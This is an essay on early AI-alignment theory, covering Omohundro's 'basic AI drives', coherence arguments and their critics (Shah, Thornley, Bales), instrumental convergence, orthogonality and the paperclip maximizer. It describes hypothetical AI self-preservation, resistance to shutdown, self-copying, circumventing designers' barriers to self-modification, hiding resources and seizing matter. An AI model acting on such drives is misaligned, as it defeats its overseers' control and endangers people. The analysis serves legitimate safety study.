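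Because the principles can conflict, he accepted that an AI would have to maximize a weighted average of them. If H, G and C are the amounts of happiness, growth and choice, this is

w₁H + w₂G + w₃C,

which is itself a single quantity to maximize. His real disagreement with Yudkowsky concerned where in the mind to put the values. He wanted to build them into its many separate processes. The process that invents concepts, for instance, would get a reward for concepts that are new and pleasant to think about. Values spread out in this way might survive a change to any one part. But Goertzel thought it almost absurd to build "Be nice to humans" into such processes, so the values he expected to last longest would not mention humans at all.

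### Loosemore's weak constraints

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay from the following decade, Loosemore argued that the familiar disasters result from one kind of design, in which the AI stores its goals as statements, calculates expected utilities and interprets the goals with extreme literalness. He quoted a later version of the smiley-face argument, in which Yudkowsky said that even an AI that correctly excluded every picture and doll would fill the galaxy with smiling human faces.

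In the alternative Loosemore called "swarm relaxation", a very large number of simple elements keep adjusting to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. No constraint decides the result alone, so a mistake in any one of them does little harm. The AI's motives work the same way as its thoughts. Suppose the AI considers making people happy by putting everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. The plan fits the constraint that happy people feel pleasure, but it conflicts with much else the AI has learned about happiness, including that people want to run their own lives and would refuse the drip. Together, these conflicts outweigh that one match.

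Loosemore offered humans as evidence. He wrote that nobody had built a human-level AI of the logical kind, but about seven billion people had minds that worked by weak constraints. He acknowledged that nobody had built a complete artificial mind that worked this way either.

Loosemore also argued that an intelligent AI would know that its concepts were vague and its reasoning fallible, so it should suspect an error if its creators called a conclusion absurd. Designers could add code that makes it consult them whenever a plan might differ from what they intended. Yudkowsky had objected that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why it would do this before asking whether they approved. A rule to ask first would block this plan if it covered everything the AI might do to influence the answer.

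The main reply to Loosemore is that an agent can understand an intention without being motivated by it. People who know why evolution gave them a desire for sex still use contraception. An AI could similarly predict every objection its programmers would raise to the dopamine drip and still choose it, because it ranks plans by the pleasure they produce. Doubting its own reasoning would not help, since a second check would confirm that the drip produces the most pleasure. It would have to doubt that pleasure was the right thing to pursue, the kind of doubt that external reference semantics was supposed to provide.

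Programmers have to write an AI's first motives before it understands much, so they cannot use its later understanding to decide what to write. Even an instruction to "do what we mean" would need a definition the AI could follow at that stage.

Loosemore's design partly answers this. If motives and thoughts use the same mechanism, what the AI learns about happiness may also change what it pursues. But humans, whom he uses as his example, often understand what other people want without caring about it. For the AI to care, some of its constraints would have to give weight to people's wishes, and having many constraints does not guarantee that any will.

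### Proof, odds and the place of humans

None of the three thought that safety required the kind of proof Yudkowsky asked for in 2005. Hibbard told Yudkowsky in 2006 that he did not believe anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, and that "more likely" was about the best anyone could do. He also thought such proofs fitted poorly with reinforcement learning, because effective learners depend on random mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas". In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), Goertzel and Pitt likewise considered a guarantee unlikely and looked for ways to improve the odds. Loosemore was more optimistic. He called the disaster scenarios extremely implausible and expected an AI with an incoherent design to notice the problem and probably make itself safer.

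They differed most over the place of humans in an AI's motives. Suppose an AI concludes that the universe would be more interesting without people. The AI in Hibbard's 2004 paper would not act on this conclusion, because human happiness is the only value that governs its behavior in the world. Goertzel's AI would weigh people's choice to go on living against the gain in growth. Loosemore's AI would act according to the constraints it had acquired, with no single value reserved for protecting humans.

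## Whether a capable agent must have a utility function

Hibbard, Goertzel and Loosemore wanted motives that were learned or spread across a machine's whole mind. Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that almost any sufficiently powerful AI, whatever its original design, would improve itself until it behaved like an expected-utility maximizer. His argument implies that the designs the other three wanted might not last, because a mind that started with many weak constraints would end up replacing them with a single utility function.

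### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on software that understands its own behavior and rewrites itself. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), he argued that such systems would converge on the type of agent von Neumann had described for economics. He gave a ten-minute version of the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, and it was later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009).

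The argument begins with a system that has a goal and takes the actions most likely to accomplish it. Once the system is powerful enough, it can also modify itself. A faster algorithm would help with everything it does afterward, so it has a strong reason to make such improvements. But a change that subtly altered its goals would have equally lasting effects, which would be bad by its present standards, so it will study itself closely before changing anything.

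A self-modifying system's goals may be hard to find because its programmers may have left them implicit in a complicated algorithm. The system can foresee that later versions will also modify themselves, and that they can serve its present goals only if they know what those goals are, so it will state them explicitly. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books but has not made this goal explicit. A random error or an arsonist's suggestion might give it the goal of burning books, and it would then work against its original goal.

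Once the goals are explicit, the system has to weigh them against each other. A robot that plays both chess and checkers must decide which to play, and a utility function specifies how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The system could use another rule, but Omohundro took von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and its later extensions to imply that an agent must behave as if it maximized expected utility or else risk losing resources without getting anything it values in return.

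Economists had started from axioms that a rational agent was supposed to accept. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro granted that an AI with a complicated history might not obey any particular set of axioms. He thought it more convincing to point out what the AI would lose by disobeying them. Nearly every goal requires space, time, matter and usable energy, and he called anything that uses these up without benefit a "vulnerability".

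Omohundro's last step was to explain why a self-improving system would remove its vulnerabilities. Traders profit from an irrational customer, and a species can profit from an irrational rival, so markets and evolution both push toward consistency. But they correct only the weaknesses that others are currently exploiting. Omohundro recalled a male bird that mistook its reflection in his car's bumper for a competitor. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month, because its ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers. A self-improving system would look for such weaknesses in advance and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. Omohundro concluded that the limit of this process is a rational economic agent.

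Omohundro drew two conclusions that need separate support. The first is that the system will behave as if it maximized expected utility. A lookup table for perfect tic-tac-toe, an example from Montana Tech lecture slides, does this without containing any utilities. The second, stated in *The Basic AI Drives*, is that the system will represent its goals as a utility function. This depends on the step about informing later versions of the system about its goals. That step is less secure, because a system could instead copy the complicated algorithm that contains its goals and improve only the parts around it.

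The starting point of Omohundro's argument also contains much of its conclusion. A system that maximizes the probability of some condition already maximizes expected utility, with a utility of 1 if the condition is met and 0 otherwise. A commenter named Richard pointed this out in September 2008, in the discussion under *My Naturalistic Awakening*. The argument therefore adds something only for systems whose goals are unclear or in conflict, which include nearly all the designs that Goertzel and Loosemore favored.

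Omohundro limited the claim to weaknesses that are not too expensive to remove. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), he treated thinking as one more use of resources and said a system should stop thinking when acting has higher expected utility. Suppose an inconsistency costs a system $3 each time it comes up, and finding and repairing it would cost $1,000. The repair is worthwhile only if the system expects the inconsistency to come up at least 334 times. On this reasoning, a self-improving system will remove common and expensive inconsistencies but may keep rare, cheap ones forever. Omohundro told the Stanford audience that nobody had yet built such a system, though he knew of at least five groups that were trying.

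### A money pump with numbers

The simplest vulnerability is a circular preference. Omohundro's example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Suppose she starts in Chicago with $100 and will pay $1 to move to any city she prefers to her current one.

| Offer | Reason she accepts | City afterward | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | Chicago | $100 |
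| Move to New York for $1 | She prefers New York to Chicago | New York | $99 |
| Move to Memphis for $1 | She prefers Memphis to New York | Memphis | $98 |
| Move to Chicago for $1 | She prefers Chicago to Memphis | Chicago | $97 |

She is back where she started and has $3 less. After 33 rounds she has $1 left. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. No utility function over the three cities fits her choices, because Memphis would need a higher utility than New York, New York than Chicago, and Chicago than Memphis. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* explains that the money can stand for time she wastes, so the loss does not depend on anyone collecting the fee.

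Inconsistent beliefs can cause a similar loss through what Omohundro calls a "Dutch bet". Suppose exactly one of two horses will win a race, and a gambler gives each a 60 percent chance. He therefore considers $6 a fair price for a ticket on either horse that pays $10 if it wins. If he buys one ticket on each, he spends $12 and collects $10 whichever horse wins, losing $2.

The traveler loses $3 only because she considers one trade at a time. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance, and refusing any of them ends the series. She can see that if she goes to Memphis, she will then accept the move to Chicago and end up there with $97. She would rather stay in New York with $99, so she takes the first trade and refuses the second, paying $1 for a city she prefers. Her preferences are still circular, but this money pump no longer works on her. Philosophers have designed more elaborate ones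 that are supposed to work even on an agent that knows every offer in advance.

Omohundro also remarked that conflict between rational parts often produces an irrational whole. This is directly relevant to minds whose motives come from many sources. For example, a mind might have three parts, each with a consistent ranking of the cities.

| Part | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
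| A | Memphis | New York | Chicago |
| B | New York | Chicago | Memphis |
| C | Chicago | Memphis | New York |

If the parts decide by majority, Memphis beats New York, New York beats Chicago, and Chicago beats Memphis, each by two votes to one. The mind as a whole then has the traveler's circular preferences and will pay to go around in the same way. But if all three must agree to a move, the mind stays where it starts, because at least one part objects to any given move. It loses nothing to this pump even though it has no ranking of the cities, so a mind can avoid going in circles without having a utility function.

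### What counts as an outcome

In the 2008 discussion, Roko dismissed Shane's utility function for the program that alternates between states A and B, arguing that every agent trivially has a utility function over whole histories. Carl pointed out that Omohundro's own paper used histories. Omohundro's talks support this. At Stanford he defined the utility function over "possible futures", and at the Singularity Summit he suggested that a chess program's utility might be the total number of games it wins in a given future. The state of the world at one moment does not include this total unless something has recorded it. Roko's objection therefore applies to Omohundro's theory as well as to Shane's reply.

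Another commenter tried to make Shane's function more precise with a version that divides time into pairs of steps. A pair scores two points if it is B followed by A, one point if only half of it is right, and none otherwise. Unlike Shane's function, this one ranks imperfect histories, so it implies what the program should do when something goes wrong. Suppose a fault develops and the command for B works only if the program sends it twice. An agent that wanted the states to alternate would start sending it twice, but Roko's program would keep sending it once. The function therefore predicts the program's behavior only in normal conditions.

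Another commenter offered a simpler counterexample, a mind with circular preferences. But even a traveler with such preferences, who pays $3 to go around three cities and end up where she started, has a utility function over histories. If she values the journey itself, the $3 bought her a tour she enjoyed. Omohundro defined exploitation as a loss with no compensating benefit to the agent "according to its own values", so nobody can call her tour a waste without knowing that she cares only about where she ends up. A money pump works only if two visits to the same city count as the same outcome. Some agents have no utility function if outcomes are cities, but every agent has one if outcomes are whole histories, and then no pattern of behavior counts as a mistake.

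The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah revived this point in 2018. By then people called arguments like Omohundro's "coherence arguments", because they conclude that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will accept losses it could have avoided. Yudkowsky, who had developed the argument further, defended the thesis that sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah agreed that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must be using a strategy that some other strategy beats, but he denied that an agent whose choices do fit one must be pursuing a goal in the ordinary sense.

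Grace (2021) illustrated Shah's objection with a creature that only twitches on the ground. The creature behaves perfectly by a function like Shane's, which rewards only the exact sequence of twitches it makes, and no trader can offer it anything it wants more. Yet nobody would expect it to gather resources or resist interference with its plans. The argument from coherence to danger therefore needs a further assumption about what the agent values.

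The blog post *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) broadly agreed with Shah but argued that the issue was more complicated than he had made it. Its author later lost confidence in its two definitions but stood by its general conclusion. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also accepted Shah's logic, but objected that he had missed an important connection between coherence and seemingly goal-directed behavior.

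In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace defended a weaker claim than the one Shah had attacked. She described a force that pushes agents toward goals, even if some coherent agents have none. The claim is plausible for the systems people are likely to build. Developers want machines that accomplish things, so a machine will probably start with several recognizable aims that sometimes conflict. It can do better at those aims by reconciling them, and it has no reason to replace them with a preference for particular twitches. But the direction of this force depends on the aims the machine already has, because coherence makes it pursue those aims more efficiently, whatever they are.

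Roko had raised another difficulty. A utility function requires a fixed set of possible states and a fixed language for describing them, and a mind that becomes much more intelligent will outgrow both. Suppose an AI's utility function depends on the amount of caloric, the fluid that chemists once believed heat to be, in a room. When the AI learns that heat is the motion of particles and that caloric does not exist, the function no longer determines what temperature it should prefer. Omohundro's argument gives the AI a reason to write down its goals clearly, but not a way to translate them into a better theory of the world.

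Two other commenters disagreed about what the theory was for. One said it was about as powerful as folk psychology, the everyday habit of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, and that both break down when somebody needs to understand how a mind works inside. The other replied that this was like complaining that microeconomics breaks down at the cellular level. That reply is fair if the theory only has to predict behavior, but Omohundro also wanted it to predict how AIs would redesign themselves, which depends on their inner workings.

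### Agents that leave some options unranked

Shah did not dispute that agents without a utility function suffer losses. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no one had proved this. He examined the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited and found that none connects avoidable losses with the lack of a utility function in the way the argument requires.

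| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences that meet certain axioms fit expected utility | Any link between breaking the axioms and suffering losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose an agent to sure losses | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any limit on preferences |
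| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy beats maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

Thornley traced the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro claimed to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities. According to Thornley, Omohundro had overlooked two of the four axioms, continuity and completeness. Completeness requires that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Omohundro had given a reason to avoid circular preferences, but an agent can avoid them and still leave some options unranked. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann, whose extension of the theorem Omohundro relied on, had called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms.

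Thornley argued that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it must always choose something, because there are two ways to lack a preference. One is indifference. Someone indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. The other is what Thornley calls a "preferential gap". Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and his long-lost wedding album may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg.

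No utility function can represent such a gap. The egg with a dollar must have a higher utility than the egg alone. The album is neither better nor worse than either of them, so its utility would have to equal both of theirs, which is impossible because those two utilities differ.

This person also seems vulnerable to a money pump. He starts with the egg and a dollar, and somebody offers him the album in exchange for both. He doesn't prefer what he has, so he may accept. He may then trade the album for the egg alone, which leaves him a dollar poorer than when he started.

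Unlike the traveler, he never has to make the losing trade, because he doesn't prefer the egg to the album. He can avoid the loss by following a policy Thornley proposed, which is never to choose anything worse than an option he has already turned down. After he gives up the egg plus a dollar, he will refuse the egg alone and keep the album.

Thornley also showed that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent knows what offers are coming, plans ahead and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it did. The agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so the agent must choose Z, even though Z is worse than Y. Y and Z are then both worse than X, so an agent that had planned ahead would have kept X and never faced this choice.

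The policy makes the agent's choices depend on its past. Two people who own identical albums may respond differently to the same offer of an egg, because only one has previously turned down an egg plus a dollar. This will seem strange to someone who thinks a good decision should depend only on what can still happen, but the agent loses nothing it cares about. Omohundro expected AIs to become consistent in order to avoid such losses.

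Thornley's result also affects the other axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives money-pump arguments for all four axioms, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. If an AI can safely have gaps in its preferences, those arguments don't apply to it either. Nobody would then have shown that every agent without a utility function must lose money this way. Circular preferences could still cause losses, as they do for the traveler who ignores future offers and loses $3 a round.

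One reply is that a mind with gaps in its preferences would gain by filling them in. Suppose two parts of a mind can each veto any trade. One trade is worth 3 to the first part and −1 to the second, and another is worth −1 to the first and 3 to the second. If the parts consider each trade separately, they veto both, but if they agree in advance to accept both, each gains 2. Parts that expect many such opportunities have a reason to agree on a fixed rate for trading off their interests, and a mind that always applies the same rate has something close to a utility function.

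The example gives the parts a reason to plan together, but that alone is not a reason to adopt a fixed rate. Both prefer the package of two trades to no trade, so they can accept it without deciding how much one part's gain is worth in terms of the other's. That question arises only when they must choose between packages that favor different parts, and then they could take turns or toss a coin instead of using a rate. A fixed rate may still be simpler and take less effort to use. If so, a utility function would be a convenient design for a mind with many parts, but Omohundro made a stronger claim for it.

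Thornley's distinction suggests a test for actual machines. If a system chooses the egg half the time and the album half the time, the tester adds a dollar to the egg. An indifferent system should now always choose the egg, while one with a gap may still choose either. The test is harder to apply to systems whose choices are partly random, as those of language models often are. Such a system might have a complete ranking and still choose the egg only 51 percent of the time after the dollar is added. Telling 51 percent from 50 takes about 10,000 trials, and with fewer the system could appear to have a gap.

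### Arbitrarily small risks

The philosopher Adam Bales defended completeness, at least for some purposes, but rejected the argument because of a different axiom. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divided the case for expecting advanced AI to maximize expected utility into three premises:

- An agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept a series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
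- Advanced AI will not accept such a series.
- Knowing that an AI behaves as if it maximized expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

He found the first premise unsupported because nobody has produced a money-pump argument for continuity. An agent violates this axiom if, for example, it considers an outcome so terrible that no benefit would make the agent accept any chance of it.

Such an agent, which violates continuity, will pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of C, or a 1 percent risk, or any smaller one. If an expected-utility maximizer counts C as equivalent to losing $10 million, which is a billion pennies, it will pay only while the risk is greater than one in a billion. Bales called the first agent's endless payments "quasi-exploitation", because it gets a slightly lower risk for each penny and so does not suffer a guaranteed loss. He doubted that every advanced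 AI would avoid behaving this way.

This gap in the argument weakens Omohundro's conclusion less than Thornley's does. If there are finitely many outcomes and an agent meets the other three axioms, it still maximizes expected utility for whatever it cares about most, and considers lesser concerns only to break exact ties. Exact ties are rare, so nearly all its behavior will serve its main concern. Someone predicting its behavior would rarely notice that it was not an expected-utility maximizer in the full sense.

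Bales suspected that a money-pump argument for completeness succeeds in his setting, and he attributed his disagreement with Thornley to their different purposes. Thornley asked whether an advanced AI would actually decide by maximizing expected utility, while Bales asked whether people could model its behavior that way. The answers can differ, as they do for the owner of the wedding album. He gave up the egg with a dollar for the album and then refused the egg alone. An observer can explain both choices by assigning a utility of 2 to the album and to the egg with a dollar, and 1 to the egg alone. The model fits these choices even though he has no such ranking. It could fail the next time, because he might keep the egg with a dollar and refuse the album even with a dollar added to it.

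The argument for the second premise is that developers can be expected to work hard to make their systems competent, and that an exploitable system is less competent. This is reasonable for the kinds of offers a system is likely to meet. It gives less reason to expect developers to remove a weakness that only a very unusual series of trades would expose, especially if removing it would take substantial resources, because the system may never lose any money through that weakness.

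### The claim that survives

Omohundro's reasoning still supports a narrower prediction about machines that already have fairly stable aims in the world and can examine and change themselves. Such a machine has a reason to remove conflicts that keep wasting its resources. The more of them it removes, the better a utility function over those aims will predict its choices. The function will fit completely only if the machine can also compare every pair of outcomes, which the threat of loss alone does not force it to do. The machine does not have to store the function anywhere.

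This justifies using expected utility as an approximate model of a capable, goal-seeking AI, as Yudkowsky did in his 2007 sketch of a decision system. It does not show that a more intelligent machine is certain to discard many motives, or preferences with gaps, if its designer wanted it to have them. Roko's 2008 request to keep other designs open was therefore reasonable.

The choice of model matters least for the third of Bales's premises. Two machines can both maximize expected utility perfectly, one for the number of chess games it wins and the other for an exact sequence of twitches. We can't tell from their consistency which will try to acquire more computers. Bales concluded that it is at least sometimes more useful to find out what goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop than to settle on a formal model of how it decides.

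## What became easier to argue: danger from ordinary goals

The expected-utility maximizer changed how people argued about dangerous AI, even as an approximate model. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected disaster mainly from a serious failure in an AI that its programmers had tried to make Friendly. In 2008 Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal, such as winning chess games, would be dangerous unless its designers took special care. Much of the reasoning behind Omohundro's claim was already in "Creating Friendly AI".

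### The Riemann Hypothesis scenario

In one of Yudkowsky's 2001 scenarios, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved statement about the distribution of prime numbers. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on the problem, which kills everyone.

For a Friendly AI, he argued, solving the problem is a subgoal of helping the person who asked, so killing that person would defeat the purpose. The AI would make this mistake only if it didn't look far enough ahead. He thought a simple rule could help prevent this: the AI would check how many grams of matter an action will affect, and think longer if the number is large. He also expected an AI capable of converting the solar system to be intelligent enough to notice that doing so was not Friendly.

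The scenario could also happen if programmers made solving the Riemann Hypothesis the AI's only supergoal. Yudkowsky wrote that this would require "sheer gibbering stupidity", but he also observed that people who worried about controlling AI often proposed subtler versions of the same mistake, turning something they wanted only as a means into a supergoal.

He called a subgoal "convergent" if it serves many different supergoals, so that it will appear even if nobody designs it in. The most obvious example is becoming more effective. An AI with a typical goal wants the future to contain a capable entity with the same goal, and its own survival is a simple way to ensure this. An equally capable entity arriving from the star Aldebaran with the same goal would serve that goal just as well.

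Not every supergoal gives an AI a lasting reason to survive. An AI that can achieve its supergoal once and for all has no reason to survive afterward, and an AI whose supergoal is to end its own existence has no reason to survive at all. Yudkowsky divided the convergent subgoals into those that programmers could use and those they should avoid.

| Subgoals to use | Subgoals to avoid |
|---|---|
| Self-enhancement | Preserving the current description of the supergoal |
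| Curiosity | Converting human bodies into computing material |
| Something equivalent to a sense of beauty | |

He wanted to avoid the first subgoal in the right-hand column because it would stop the AI from improving its understanding of Friendliness. He noted of the second that the AI would convert the whole solar system, even if this might bring it only a tiny benefit, if none of its goals concerned the way things are now.

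Suppose a proof has a value of 1, and an AI has a 99.9 percent chance of finding one with its present computers and a 99.99 percent chance if it converts the solar system into computers. Conversion then adds 0.0009 to the expected value. An AI that cares only about the proof will convert the solar system, but one that also gives the loss of humanity a value of just −0.001 will not. A Friendly AI would count that loss as far greater, so Yudkowsky could write that convergent subgoals were not "a killer problem for Friendly AI". They were useful for predicting what an AI would do if its Friendliness failed completely, and he considered the subgoal of converting the solar system the main reason to prevent such a failure.

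### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro started with an AI that nobody had tried to make Friendly. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro predicted that a robot built to play chess would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its designers were very careful. He used the word "drive" for a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and his argument gives the chess robot at least six:

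- To improve itself, because a better algorithm will help it win every later game. If its designers block access to its code, it will treat the barrier as one more problem to solve. If they make it dislike changing its own code, it can build another machine to run the improved version.
- To become rational, by removing conflicts among its goals and stating them as a utility function.
- To preserve its utility function, because a robot that comes to prefer checkers will win fewer games of chess.
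- To protect its measure of success. A robot that wants to win real games gains nothing by raising the number on its internal counter. But if its designers define its utility as that number, it will raise the number and stop playing.
- To protect itself, because it can't play chess if someone turns it off. It may also copy itself onto other machines.
- To acquire space, time, matter and usable energy, because it can pursue almost any goal better with more of them.

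Omohundro (2007) grouped the drives differently, as efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. He thought self-preservation might lead a system to copy itself, model its opponents' strategies and hide its energy supplies.

He allowed three exceptions to the drive to preserve a utility function. An AI's function might refer to the stored copy of itself, for example by rewarding the AI for the time this copy has the value zero. The AI might delete parts of its function that take up a lot of memory and that it never expects to use. It might adopt a desire for revenge and let a rival see this to deter an attack.

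Yudkowsky had listed several of these tendencies in 2001. In his theory, self-improvement and resource acquisition had to serve Friendliness, so the AI would give them up wherever they harmed people. The same reasoning applies to Omohundro's robot, but its goal is chess. It would give up any drive that interfered with chess, but harming people doesn't interfere with chess.

In 2001 Yudkowsky treated an AI with no concern for people as a Friendly AI that had failed, or as the work of very foolish programmers. Omohundro pointed out that an AI would also have no concern for people if its designers gave it an ordinary task and nothing else. On this view, lack of concern was the default, and designers had to act to prevent it. By then Yudkowsky had also concluded that his own 1997 design would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, so he had reason to know that programmers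 could make this mistake without being foolish.

The argument is easy to apply too widely. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) took Omohundro to be describing existing kinds of AI. Omohundro said that the argument covered those kinds once they became sufficiently powerful. An ordinary chess program compares only board positions, so however well it plays, it has no reason to stop someone from turning off the computer. The drives require a system that can predict events in the world, including what will happen to itself, and act on those predictions.

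### Any goal with any intelligence

In the formula for expected utility, the utility function only supplies the numbers for comparing outcomes. Intelligence helps an AI think of more actions and estimate the probabilities of their outcomes more accurately. If programmers replace the utility function with another, the AI can search for actions and predict their results exactly as before. This is why it is wrong to reply, as people often do, that a machine intelligent enough to outwit its makers would realize that winning at chess is a foolish goal. Yudkowsky had believed something similar in 1998, when he expected a superintelligence to discard an arbitrary goal as it would a false belief.

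Suppose an AI runs a factory and has three plans.

| Plan | Doses of medicine | Paperclips |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old machines | 100 | 100 |
| Rebuild the factory for medicine | 900 | 0 |
| Rebuild the factory for paperclips | 0 | 5,000 |

An AI whose utility is the number of doses will rebuild for medicine, and one whose utility is the number of paperclips will rebuild for paperclips, even though both make the same predictions. A more intelligent paperclip AI might find a fourth plan that produces 9,000 paperclips, but finding it would give the AI no reason to value medicine. The AI could consider changing its utility function, but it would decide against it because it would predict that the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

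Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this idea the orthogonality thesis. Under this thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, his term for a supergoal. A superintelligence might want only to calculate the digits of pi or to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

David Hume held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an AI could learn every fact about morality and still not care. Bostrom argued that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An AI's existing desires might override any motive that came from its beliefs. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring any beliefs that motivate it, or be so alien that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires.

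Bostrom defined intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will occur on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational but could still be an excellent planner. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, which discusses the same thesis, suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word for this kind of intelligence. People who think real intelligence includes wisdom can reject Bostrom's definition, but they would still have to worry about a machine that plans superbly without being wise.

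The thesis concerns only which minds are possible. Bostrom added that a superintelligence that cares only about pi would probably be easier to build than one that cares about human welfare, but this is a separate claim about engineering. The formula also assumes that an AI's goals are separate from the rest of its mind. In Loosemore's design, the same network of weak constraints produces both thoughts and motives, so nobody could replace the motives without changing the thoughts. Intelligent minds of this kind might still have terrible goals, but the formula does not show that they could.

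The 2001 theory already distinguished supergoals from beliefs, and Yudkowsky relied on this distinction when he argued that curiosity could not replace Friendliness. By the same reasoning, an AI that makes every choice for the sake of chess has no reason to abandon chess.

### What the utility function leaves out

The Outcome Pump in "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" kills the woman its user wants to save, because the user specified only her distance from the burning building. A utility function that depends only on distance ranks even a slightly greater distance above her survival.

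Yudkowsky gave two further versions of the argument on Overcoming Bias. In "Fake Utility Functions" (2007), he discussed people who believed they had found one simple moral principle to give an AI. When someone pointed out a terrible consequence, they would explain why the principle did not recommend it. He argued that they were using all their values to choose acceptable outcomes and then crediting the principle, whereas an AI given only the principle would lack those other values. In "Value is Fragile" (2009), he imagined an AI with nearly all human values but no desire for new experiences. It might find the single best experience and repeat it forever.

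Including a value in an AI's utility function does not always protect that value. Suppose an AI can divide 100 units of land, with x units going to paperclip factories and y to farms. The table compares three utility functions.

| Land for farms | Utility x | Utility x + 0.5y | Utility x + 10√y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 75 | 87.5 | 125 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The first function gives farms no value, so the AI builds none. In the second, a unit of farmland is worth half as much as a unit of factory land, but the AI still builds no farms because every unit is worth more as a factory. In the third, the first few farms are very valuable and each additional one is worth less, so the AI keeps 25 units of farmland, the division with the highest utility. Programmers therefore have to get the weights right as well as the list of values.

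The argument also depends on a conflict between what the function counts and what it omits. If the factories need workers and the workers need food, the first AI will keep some farms until it can replace the workers. Bostrom described a similar danger with the AI that calculates pi. It might cooperate with people as long as that produced the most digits, and destroy them once it expected doing so to produce more.

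Yudkowsky had made the central point in 2001, when he wrote that programmers who gave an AI a proof as its only supergoal would leave out the fact that they didn't want the proof "badly enough to kill six billion people". The later version, stated in terms of a utility function, is easier to calculate with. Anything the function leaves out counts for exactly zero, and no common sense makes up for the omission.

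### The same dangers in the language of goals

Bostrom showed that most of these dangers can be described without a utility function. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits him with the best-known example, an AI that maximizes paperclips. In his 2003 article, "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose "top goal" is to manufacture paperclips and that turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. He also used the word "supergoal", as Yudkowsky had in 2001.

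Bostrom's 2012 paper names the idea of convergent subgoals "instrumental convergence" and again relies mainly on goals, mentioning utility functions only in passing. It lists self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources as things that would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that an AI might feel and resist. He noted that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

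He also did not rely on coherence arguments. An AI that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having inconsistent beliefs. Thornley's criticism of those arguments, even if right, therefore does not affect most of Bostrom's case.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, also made the argument without utility functions. An AI whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to friends.

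Expected utility is more useful for explaining the danger of a modest goal. In a footnote, Bostrom considered an expected-utility maximizer that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be certain that it has counted correctly or that every clip meets the specifications. Suppose success is worth 1, the AI is 99 percent sure it has succeeded, and each further check, with any repairs, halves the chance that it has failed. The first check adds 0.005 to its expected utility, the second 0.0025, the third 0.00125 and the fourth 0.000625. If checking doesn't reduce its utility, the AI will keep checking forever and may keep acquiring resources for more checks. If each check reduces its utility by 0.001, it will stop after the third.

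A person with the same goal would count the clips and stop, so the ordinary word "goal" makes this danger easy to miss. But Yudkowsky could have made this argument with his original formula. The 2001 theory also ranked actions by expected value, so an AI with 32 paperclips as its supergoal would have checked them in the same way.

### How far power-seeking follows from a goal

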